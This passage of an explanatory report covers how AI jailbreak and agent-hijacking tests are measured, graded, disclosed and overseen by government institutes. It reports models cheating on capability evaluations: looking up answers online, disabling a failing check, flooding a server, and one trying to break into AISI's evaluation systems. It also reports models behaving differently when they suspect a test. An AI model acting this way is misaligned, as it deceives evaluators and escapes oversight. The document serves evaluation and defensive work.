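Chouldechova and colleagues then tested repetition without any jailbreak. They gave a smaller Llama 2 model 160 plain requests from another study, 50 times each, and for 83% of the requests the grader counted at least one answer as harmful. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in that other study had scored 88%, also with about 50 tries. Different graders produced the two figures, so the comparison is rough, but the jailbreak may have added very little beyond the effect of repetition.

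Many of those 160 requests weren't harmful. One asked how subscriptions to adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering the ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, might break it in seven and wouldn't in two. A high success rate on such a list partly measures how often a model answers harmless questions.

Testers can compare systems even though a good attacker uses different attacks on each. They can give attackers the same goals, time, access and number of attempts against every system, and let them choose their own methods. CAISI did something close to this when it ran one search program against several models. Its success rates of 57% and 80% for hijacking the same agent differ only because it made one attempt in the first case and 25 in the second.

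### Luck in small samples

Even a well-designed test can give a misleading result by chance. If each attack has probability p of succeeding, the probability that n independent attacks all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ.

| True success rate | Chance of no successes in 30 tests |
|---|---|
| 1% | 74% |
| 5% | 21% |
| 10% | 4% |
| 20% | 0.1% |

Testers who see no successful attacks in 30 tests can be fairly confident that the true success rate isn't much above 10%, but 5% remains quite plausible. As a rule of thumb, seeing no successes in n tests rules out rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence. Ruling out a 1% rate takes about 300 tests, and ruling out a rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000.

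The calculation assumes that the 30 tests are a fair sample of the attacks that matter. Thirty rewordings of one malicious email would show little about other emails. Real attackers also look for whatever works instead of choosing at random. The 10% limit applies to the average attack of the kind tested, so they may still find one that works nearly every time.

The same reasoning applies when some attacks succeed. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide by Canada's AI safety institute, recommends publishing a confidence interval with almost every result. If a model gets 83 of 100 questions right, the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that gets 87 right may be no better.

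Testers can also make an interval too narrow by counting repeated runs instead of distinct scenarios. Running ten scenarios 100 times each produces 1,000 results, but these show mostly how the agent behaves in those ten scenarios. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* warns that common ways of analysing benchmarks can confuse different notions of performance or misstate the uncertainty. NIST used 22 models and three benchmarks to try a statistical method that estimates how hard each question is and separates the sources of variation in the scores. The method can then estimate how a model would do on similar questions outside the benchmark, which is usually what a reader wants to know.

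### Graders that make mistakes

More tests reduce the effect of luck, but they don't correct a grader that keeps making the same mistake. Suppose a grader recognises a share T of the real successes and wrongly counts a share F of the failures as successes. If the true success rate is α, the measured rate will on average be

T × α + F × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two systems both succeed half the time, and the grader is right about 80% of the answers from each. For one system, the grader catches 90% of successful attacks but also counts 30% of failed ones as successes, so the measured success rate is 60%. For the other, it catches 76% of successes and miscounts 16% of failures, so the measured rate is 46%. A reader would conclude that the second system is clearly safer, although the only difference is in which mistakes the grader makes.

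False alarms matter most when real successes are rare. If attacks succeed 1% of the time and the grader miscounts 5% of failures as successes, the measured rate will be about 6%, and most of the recorded successes will be false.

The choice of grader can change which model appears more vulnerable. In one study that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a rule-based grader found that a jailbreak succeeded 24% of the time against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When ChatGPT did the grading, the rates were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

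A grader can also look accurate while missing nearly everything it is meant to catch. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, had eight AI graders label the same 900 answers to jailbreak attempts as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish, then repeated this with 900 answers from another model. The table gives the percentage of answers that each grader labelled as compliance.

| Grader | First set | Second set |
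|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.1 | 5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 12.2 | 7.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9 | 14.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0 | 19.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 22.7 | 17.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.8 | 18.2 |

On the second set, Llama-3.1-8B found no successful jailbreaks, yet it agreed with the reference grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 78% of the answers. Agreement was high because Gemini had labelled 72% of the answers as refusals, which are easy to recognise. Llama labelled most of the compliant answers as evasive, apparently because it relied more on their style than their content. A researcher who checked only the agreement rate could have used Llama as the grader and declared an unsafe model safe.

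Without the three smallest graders, the highest rate is still two to three times the lowest. The higher figures may not be too high. Bin Safi's estimates of the compliance rate, based on human labels for a sample of the answers, were 27% and 28%, compared with 17% and 15% for Gemini on the same answers. The samples were small, so those estimates are imprecise.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared AI graders with human labels on 596 answers. A classifier trained for this task caught 97% of the successful attacks, but about one in six of the answers it flagged was a false alarm. Three general chat models raised fewer false alarms in most cases but caught between 6% and 65% of the successful attacks. A reader who knows only that an AI model graded the answers therefore can't tell whether the reported success rate is too high or too low.

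If testers know the grader's error rates, they can correct for them. In the example with the measured rate of 60%, the true rate is (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), or 50%. But they have to measure the errors separately for each system and type of attack, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend, so people have to read many of the answers. Hijacking tests that use code to check the outcome largely avoid the problem.

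### When a red team finds nothing

A single successful attack proves that a weakness exists, whatever the sample size, but finding no successful attacks proves much less. Bengio and colleagues write that failing to identify risks doesn't mean the risks are low, and that red teams often miss flaws when they have limited access or resources.

How far a clean report can be trusted depends on how likely the team was to find a flaw if there was one. Suppose 80 out of 100 products have a serious flaw, and a hurried team finds it 30% of the time. The team will give a clean report to 56 flawed products and 20 sound ones, so a product with a clean report still has a 74% chance of being flawed. If the team finds the flaw 95% of the time, only four flawed products get a clean report, and the chance falls to about 17%.

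The figure of 80 is invented, but AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, so a buyer has good reason to start out sceptical. The buyer will rarely know how likely a team was to find a flaw, but can look at the team's record, how much time it had and what access it had to the system.

Bengio and colleagues write that a red team's findings can depend on who is on the team, what instructions they receive, how many rounds of attack they run, and whether the model can use tools. When testing the office assistant, a team of chemists may miss an attack that a specialist in email fraud would try early on. Testers told to look for leaks may ignore that the assistant misleads its user. An attack that fails in the first round may give the team the idea for one that works in the fifth. If the assistant can't send email during the test, the testers won't find out that it would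 have sent the payroll.

Bengio and colleagues also mention research that questions whether red teaming can give reproducible results at all. Irreproducible results are a serious problem for anyone ranking systems by their attack success rates. They matter less to a developer trying to find and fix weaknesses, because an attack that works is useful even if another team would have missed it. Chouldechova and colleagues likewise criticize the use of red teaming for comparisons, but don't object to red teaming that only looks for examples of failure.

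### Models that break the rules of a test

A capability test's result may be wrong because the model cheated. AISI defines cheating as reaching a goal through an action that is outside the scope of the task or against its rules. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported on five models that had to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into simulated systems. All five sometimes tried to cheat without being prompted to.

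AISI analysed 475 runs per model. GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 67 (14.1%), according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The rates were 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. With samples of this size, the gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol could easily be due to chance, but the one between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably real, at least for these tasks.

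When models cheated, they commonly searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that weren't the target, or probed the test software for the answer. In one case, AISI had misconfigured a task so that it was impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt could have succeeded if its systems had been less secure.

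AISI found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it attempted to cheat. It thinks the developer's training methods matter a lot. Five models from two companies are too few to rule out a link, but the result gives no reason to expect more capable models to cheat less. Asking the models doesn't solve the problem either, because they described their cheating as wrong in fewer than half of the cases.

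An AI monitor identified these cheating attempts by reading the record of each run. It may have missed some, so AISI treats the rates as lower bounds. The rates also include failed attempts. AISI's staff review transcripts by hand before publishing a capability result, and as far as AISI knows, cheating hasn't inflated any of its published scores. But cheating significantly affected another evaluator's results, in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

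CAISI found successful cheating in its own older results. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman distinguish cases in which an agent gets hold of the solution from cases in which it satisfies the automatic grader without doing the task. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles from past competitions, agents sometimes found the answers in online articles. On SWE-bench Verified, one model looked up how programmers had later fixed the bug it was meant to fix, and another switched off the failing check.

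Agents succeeded by looking up the answer in only 0.3% of Cybench runs and 0.1% of SWE-bench runs, and by gaming the grader in another 0.2% of SWE-bench runs. Such small shares would hardly change a score. The rate was higher, at 4.8%, on CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, where agents have to attack a server through a particular known flaw. Some agents instead overwhelmed the server until it stopped responding, and the grader counted that as a success.

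A few faulty tasks can distort a comparison between models. CAISI analysed 15 CVE-Bench tasks and saw that several models had found the same loopholes in some of them. With 15 equally weighted tasks, a model that cheats on one gains almost seven percentage points.

CAISI's figures are much lower than AISI's, but the two don't conflict, because CAISI counted runs in which cheating succeeded, while AISI counted attempts. CAISI also saw many failed attempts. For example, agents often guessed the answer to a puzzle but never got it right. The institutes also tested different models on different tasks, so the difference between their figures doesn't measure a trend.

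Evaluators can prevent some cheating by fixing loopholes, stating the rules clearly and cutting off internet access, as AISI now does by default in its cyber tests. To catch the rest, they have to read the logs of what the agent did. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), written by staff of AISI, CAISI and other organisations, sets out a procedure for using these logs to check whether a test worked as intended. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that publishers of major benchmarks and leaderboards should be expected to release the logs, with restrictions on access where necessary.

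### Which way the errors push

Cheating mostly inflates capability scores. In a security test, however, an attacker who finds an unexpected route has usually found a real weakness. If a stranger can stop an AI office assistant from working by flooding it with email, the company has a problem, even if the testers were looking for a more sophisticated attack. The exception is an attack that fools the grader instead of the system. An automated attacker that keeps whatever the grader scores highly could produce many of these false successes.

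| Problem | Capability score | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Agent looks up the answer | Too high | Usually unaffected |
| Agent or attacker fools the grader | Too high | Too high |
| Grader misses real successes | Too low | Too low |
| Testers use poor tools or prompts, or weak attackers | Too low | Too low |
| Testers choose the best of many methods and score it on the same tasks | Too high | Too high |
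| Model behaves differently because it suspects a test | Too low if it holds back | Too low if it is unusually careful |

This kind of suspicion is now common. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and may behave differently than they do in real use.

Errors that understate how often attacks succeed are the most dangerous, because they make a system look safer than it is and nobody is likely to complain. A developer has every reason to look for a mistake when its product's measured hijacking rate is too high, but it may never look for one when the rate is too low, and its customers have no way to check for themselves.

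### What the International Network has agreed

Government institutes have started to agree on how to avoid these errors. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It met in San Diego in December 2025 and published its first points of agreement in February 2026.

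AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* recommends that evaluators decide what a test is for before they run it, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, check the results for faults even when money is short, and state how uncertain they are. It also recommends considering different languages, since safeguards may work less well in some than in others. Many of the published results in this field don't meet these standards.

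The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science had turned these points into detailed guidance by the time it met in Seoul in July. The network tells evaluators to use the same grading criteria for every model they compare, and to check AI graders against human judgements on a representative sample. Evaluators should also run each question several times, report the uncertainty, keep complete logs, and read transcripts for signs of cheating. If a model's output includes a statement that it may be in a test, they should report this with the results.

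Under the guidance, evaluators should also adjust their methods on one set of questions and take the final score from another. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions for adjustments and 20–30% for the score. CAISI took the same precaution when it chose hijacking attacks to use on GLM-5.2.

The guidance doesn't cover red teaming, safeguard tests, tests of agents or the interpretation of results. Much of it would still help a security tester, especially the advice on graders. But an evaluator could follow all of it and still run a hijacking test with a weak attacker, because the document doesn't warn against this.

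In February, the network had also listed five open questions:

- whether to base each test on a theory of how harm would occur
- what to put first when resources are limited
- what to publish and what to withhold
- how flexible report templates should be
- how to test whole systems as well as models

By the Seoul meeting, individual members had published answers to some of these questions. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the French institute's advice to ask what decision a test will inform, start with light testing, and test more thoroughly only if there are signs of something to find. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* argues that tests of a system must reflect its purpose and how people use it.

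These are the views of individual members, and the network hasn't adopted them as common practice. Its guidance still leaves open which checks an evaluator with little money should do first and whether cheaper versions of a test are good enough. Its members plan to work on agents next, which would bring the guidance closer to covering hijacking tests.

Members that agree on methods may still want different things from the network. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says CAISI will use the discussions to advocate for US interests as well as for good measurement. This needn't affect the technical advice, but members could find it harder to agree on which risks to test for.

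### What a published result must state

The company comparing models A and B needs to know whether the 2% and the 6% estimate the same thing. The table lists the details that both reports would have to give, drawing on recommendations from Chouldechova and colleagues, Bin Safi and ISED. The entries are invented for a test of the office assistant.

| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To find out whether a stranger can steal files by email |
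| System | Model version, settings and date; filters on; assistant can email outsiders |
| Attacker | Two specialists with 40 hours each, who could read the assistant's logs |
| Goals | Send the payroll file or a client list to an outside address |
| Attempts | Five per scenario; one success is enough |
| Result and uncertainty | 6 of 200 scenarios, or 3%, with a 95% interval of about 1–6% |
| Grading | A program checked the outside mailbox; staff read 50 transcripts and found no errors |
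| Problems during the test | The assistant mentioned a possible test in 12 scenarios |
| Conflicts of interest | The developer paid for the test |

If an AI model did the grading, the report should also give the model's exact version, its instructions, its error rates against human labels, and the number of answers it assigned to each label. In Bin Safi's test, those counts would have immediately exposed the worst grader, which labeled about 180 answers evasive and none compliant.

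When two reports differ on one of these details, a reader can sometimes still tell whether the difference makes the gap between their results look larger or smaller. If testers hijacked model A in 2% of scenarios with five attempts each, and model B in 6% with one attempt each, then giving both the same number of attempts would probably widen the gap. But if model A's testers had an afternoon and model B's had a month, the two figures don't show which model is safer, and the company would have to test both under the same conditions to find out.

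## Reporting the findings, and who sees them

A company can compare how often two models get hijacked only if somebody has published the rates. Testers who find a weakness, such as a way to make an AI office assistant send out the payroll, usually tell the developer first, because criminals could copy the attack if it were published before the developer had blocked it. The developer then tries to fix the weakness, somebody checks the fix, and the testers publish all, part or none of the finding.

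For decades, software security researchers who found a flaw have reported it privately, waited a few months while the vendor wrote a patch, and then published their findings. The *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains to organisations of every size how to receive such reports.

### Adapting disclosure to AI safeguards

*From bugs to bypasses*, a September 2025 post that UK AISI wrote with the NCSC, examines how far the same approach could work for AI safeguards. It covers programmes that invite outsiders to report ways past a model's safeguards, with or without a reward. According to Parsons (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards*, the post includes agent hijacking among these ways, so both a jailbreak and the payroll email would qualify.

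Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* summarises the advice. A developer should define the programme's scope, so that participants know what counts as success, and deal with the weaknesses it can find by itself before inviting outsiders. It should also make reports easy to track and reproduce. Sorting through the reports may take a lot of staff time, and Rowe, in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, adds that a developer without mature security processes might mishandle them. AISI and the NCSC also warn that a programme doesn't in itself make a model more secure.

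Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends that a report state the system, the time, the steps to follow and how often the unwanted output appears. Attacks on language models don't work every time, so a developer who doesn't know the frequency may try the attack a few times without success and dismiss the report as mistaken.

### Why a jailbreak is harder to fix than a bug

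An engineer can usually fix a software bug by changing particular lines of code. OpenAI took one business day to fix the problem that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. A jailbreak, however, doesn't come from a faulty line that an engineer can correct. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that a machine-learning model is shaped by data rather than by a programmer's logic, so its weaknesses are often hard to identify precisely but easy to exploit.

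Programmers can prevent SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types a database command into a form. Security on Screen's *Mistaking AI vulnerability could lead to large-scale breaches, NCSC warns* reports the NCSC's view that prompt injection may never be preventable in the same way.

A developer can respond to a jailbreak by retraining the model or adjusting a filter. A narrow fix may stop only the reported wording, while a broad one may block legitimate customers. For example, if the jailbreak disguises a request for malicious software as a security exercise, the developer could block all requests described that way, but security teams could then no longer use the model for real exercises.

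Developers and researchers disagree about how long repairs should take. Google says disclosure programmes aren't the right solution for jailbreaks because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. Both could be right, since a company may fix one jailbreak within days but take years to make a model hard to jailbreak in general. AISI has jailbroken every system it has tested, which suggests that quick repairs haven't yet produced lasting protection.

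To check a repair, testers should run the attack many times, try variations on it, and give the assistant ordinary work to see whether the repair has made it less useful. Suppose the payroll email worked half the time before the repair and then fails ten times in a row. If nothing had changed, that would happen only about once in a thousand, so the repair has almost certainly helped. But if the repair reduced the success rate to 5%, ten failures in a row would still happen 60% of the time. Testers would need about 60 failures in a row to rule out a rate of 5%.

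### Who can report a weakness

Government testers often have direct contact with developers, but an independent researcher may have no one to report to. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% offered no way to report a vulnerability and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they had. SpaceXAI gave an email address for problems with its models, but when Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak in October 2025, he received only an automated reply.

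OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that help with biological, chemical and similar weapons, but participants have to sign confidentiality agreements. Anthropic's agreement bars them from disclosing even weaknesses that have already been fixed, without the company's consent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is unclear whether a participant may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. Attacks often work on several companies' models, so an agreement with one developer could leave another's customers exposed.

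Anthropic's newer programme for reporting jailbreaks of Fable 5 has fewer restrictions. Anyone can submit a report without signing an agreement. They can also tell other affected developers, and they can publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. However, the programme covers only jailbreaks related to hacking, and Anthropic doesn't pay for reports.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade jailbreaks on a common scale and notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time. It would help researchers publish after the companies had reasonable time to make repairs. It would also release figures on how often people jailbreak each model and how quickly its developer responds, which would be useful to buyers. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so he has both a professional interest in how companies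 treat outside testers and first-hand experience of it. He says companies listen to his organisation but dispute how severe its findings are and don't promise to act on them.

Part of this system may already be taking shape. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC, which has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988. FLARE-AI still depends on developers choosing to respond to the reports.

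### The dispute over Fable 5

A finding can also go to the government. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called officials about a jailbreak of Anthropic's Fable 5 two days after the model's release. At least five other companies called too. By the next evening, the administration had imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos, and Fable 5 had gone offline.

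Officials considered the jailbreak a threat to national security. Anthropic said it was fairly simple, would work on other models and didn't reveal a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who said the researchers had found software vulnerabilities by asking what any defender would ask. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the shutdown by fixing the problem or pausing access.

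CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but Transformer reports that CAISI's evaluations had little apparent influence on the decision. The controls were gone by 1 July.

The two sides had no agreed way to settle how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic later acknowledged this and published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks. According to Fortune (2026), the company planned to work with others, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, on common scoring and a shared response plan. It also promised to give federal testers early access to its models and, according to The Decoder, to share newly discovered jailbreaks with the government quickly.

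AISI and the NCSC had listed severity as an open question nine months earlier, noting that it is especially hard to judge without knowing where a model will be used. The Fable 5 dispute adds another difficulty, since defenders and attackers often ask for the same help. A useful severity scale would have to account for how much a model's answer adds to what other models already provide. It would also need graders other than the developer, which has a reason to choose a low score.

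### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

Ten days before the Fable 5 shutdown, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the NSA its role in categorizing AI models. The order directs the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, to develop a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the NSA's director decides whether a model meets the threshold.

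The order also calls for a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model it is still developing would be covered. The developer can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which may happen well before the public release. It can help choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order doesn't authorise any requirement for a licence or advance approval.

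These benchmarks measure what a model can do to other people's computers, not how well it resists hijacking or jailbreaks. A buyer therefore can't judge a model's own security from the designation. The agencies could perhaps test that security during the 30 days if the developer agreed, but the order doesn't call for it.

The order also creates a clearinghouse led by the Treasury. It coordinates the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches, so it isn't the jailbreak clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want.

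The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the order sets no deadline for telling a developer whether its model is covered, and that it provides for sharing assessments only "as appropriate". A developer that doesn't know the standard or see the evidence has little basis for challenging a designation. The firm also notes that the ban on licensing doesn't address export controls, and it considers covered models strong candidates for them.

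The Fable 5 shutdown showed how much pressure export controls can put on a developer. One person familiar with the matter called the result "a de-facto licensing regime", and an official told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration. A developer may therefore have strong reasons to join an officially voluntary framework.

The agencies had until 1 August to finish, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. In *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that an official said the agencies had met the deadline and were discussing the next steps, but quotes no results. Little is public about how the agencies have used the framework since.

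### Why CAISI's reports stopped, and when

CAISI used to be the US government body that published its test findings. A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the administration put the order into effect. According to Gizmodo's summary of the Journal's story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, CAISI was expected to continue testing models internally.

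Yet NIST published CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, and CAISI's joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI appeared later that month. In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article on ABC News, again said that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that in August Congress had begun asking about the missing reports.

The simplest explanation consistent with these accounts is that the pause had an exception for Chinese models. Both July assessments were about Chinese models and used American ones only for comparison, and evaluating adversaries' AI is part of CAISI's remit. Publishing such results also had political support. On 30 June, Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) praised CAISI's public reports on DeepSeek for helping companies avoid unsafe Chinese models. But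 officials may have lifted the pause in July and restored it later. The White House didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

Some of the centre's work does become public. NIST has continued to issue guidance, and in October Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with CAISSI, the centre's new name. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tested about 30 models on it. The models usually answered even when they identified that the answer could be put to harmful use. The public learned this from Scale, a private partner that chose what to release.

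### Money, leadership and the White House

CAISSI has had no permanent director since July. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months, according to Stanciuc's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026). The head of NIST is now the acting director.

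The Associated Press puts CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its UK counterpart, AISI. Transformer puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, because it includes half of a $10 million loan spread over two years, and says AISI has almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a UK budget of $80 million to $90 million. A bill in Congress would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million and write its duties into law. An earlier draft of another bill proposed $100 million.

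Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Others argue that closer ties to the White House could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

The argument for having a centre report to the White House has some merit, because CAISI's independence hadn't given it much influence. CAISI had technical experts and access to the models, but it played only a marginal role when the administration decided what to do about Fable 5. A centre that reports to the White House may at least have its findings read before the next such decision.

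But closeness is riskier when the centre doesn't publish. If CAISI found that an American company's agent was easy to hijack and the White House softened the conclusion, outsiders would need the data to check it. In May, the Commerce Department announced CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported. Later that month, the department removed a web page about the agreements without explanation.

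### How much to publish

Testers can publish a result without publishing the attack behind it, and past projects have divided the information in different ways.

| Work | Who saw the details | What the public saw |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Scores and settings, but not the private test questions |
| AISI's work on OpenAI's safeguards in 2025 | AISI and OpenAI | Short accounts of some findings |
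| Gray Swan's hijacking contest | AISI, CAISI and, for its own models, each participating developer | Success rates for named models and 95 attacks |
| GAO's covert tests | GAO | A report that identifies the platforms' results only by letter |
| The NSA's cyber benchmarks | Government agencies, and developers "as appropriate" | No results, because the process is classified |

The best reason for secrecy is that attackers read the reports too. They can use a working jailbreak immediately, and they can learn where to start even from a result without the attack text. If a report said an assistant was especially vulnerable to instructions in calendar entries, a criminal would try those first. Publishing test questions also makes a test less useful. Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, which means they score higher on those tests than their general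 ability justifies.

Developers may also share more with testers who keep their findings private. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the two institutes non-public tools and information that neither institute could have forced them to share. A company that expected testers to publicize every weakness might offer less access next time, and the testers would then find fewer weaknesses for it to fix.

One argument for publishing findings is that buyers need them. A hospital or small business can't run its own red team against every model it considers, and a developer's claims about its own product are a poor substitute. The Associated Press contrasts AI with cars, for which the US road safety agency publishes crash-test data and sets national standards. Researchers benefit too, and Budd argues that open findings help everyone who builds models or tests.

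Publication also exposes mistakes. GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score differs between two assessments, and readers can see this because both figures are public. If the NSA's benchmark has a similar inconsistency near its threshold, a developer could face extra scrutiny because of noise in the test, and nobody outside the government would know.

Most of the case for secrecy concerns attack methods and weaknesses that developers haven't yet repaired. These concerns justify removing the attack text and waiting for a repair, but they are a weaker reason to withhold success rates indefinitely. Waiting helps less with open-weight models because developers can't repair copies that people have already downloaded, though it does give companies that run the models time to add filters. The argument about access is harder to dismiss because nobody can measure what developers would have shared under different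 rules.

The UK's experience suggests that a government body can publish quite a lot and still get access. The AISI red team lists 14 publications from February 2025 to November 2026. Four appeared after the American pause in June, including results for named models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Transformer found that the companies' own reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable 5 listed several vulnerabilities discovered by AISI, but none by CAISI.

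AISI also has close ties to the government. Its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI, and a former chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ became its interim director in September 2025. So a testing body can work closely with political leaders and still publish.

AISI's openness has limits, though. It compared how long it took to jailbreak two systems but didn't name them, so buyers can't use the comparison to choose between them. Many of its publications are about methods rather than products.

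### Separating the standard from the decision

Some benefits of outside scrutiny don't require publishing classified results. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that Executive Order 14409 lets the NSA's director both set the standard for covered models and decide which models meet it. An error in the standard could then affect every decision without being noticed. The order has several agencies develop the process together but leaves the determination to the director.

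The federation proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon, act as outside assessors. They already have secure facilities and staff who can handle classified work, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The federation also wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, since companies that want early access to the strongest models currently can't tell whether they qualify.

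Adding an assessor would take time, which could be a problem if the government has a model for only 30 days. The assessors would also be less independent of the NSA than of the developers, because they work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. Even so, a second technical team would be more likely to catch a faulty benchmark than the team that wrote it. The public would still not see the benchmark or the results.

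### The auditors due by the end of the year

The administration is also relying on private auditors. Reuters (December 2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December 2026. The companies had signed a voluntary pact with President Trump in September, but the Associated Press noted in November that the administration hadn't said how it would monitor compliance. The December deadline gives it at least one thing to check.

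Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so the auditors may begin without a common standard. It's also unclear how much security testing they will do. An audit of internal controls might check who can copy a model's weights or whether staff respond to vulnerability reports on time, without including any test attacks on the company's agents.

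Companies that choose and pay their own auditors may prefer lenient ones. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) describes a bipartisan House bill from July that would require security audits for developers of the most powerful models and have the Commerce Department accredit the auditors. The draft bill that proposed $100 million for CAISI would also have had the agency run auditor licensing, though developers wouldn't have had to follow the auditors' recommendations.

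Accreditation could keep out incompetent auditors, but it wouldn't by itself let customers see what audits find. If the six companies keep the audits private, a business choosing an AI office assistant will learn that each developer has an auditor, but not how often the assistant leaks files.
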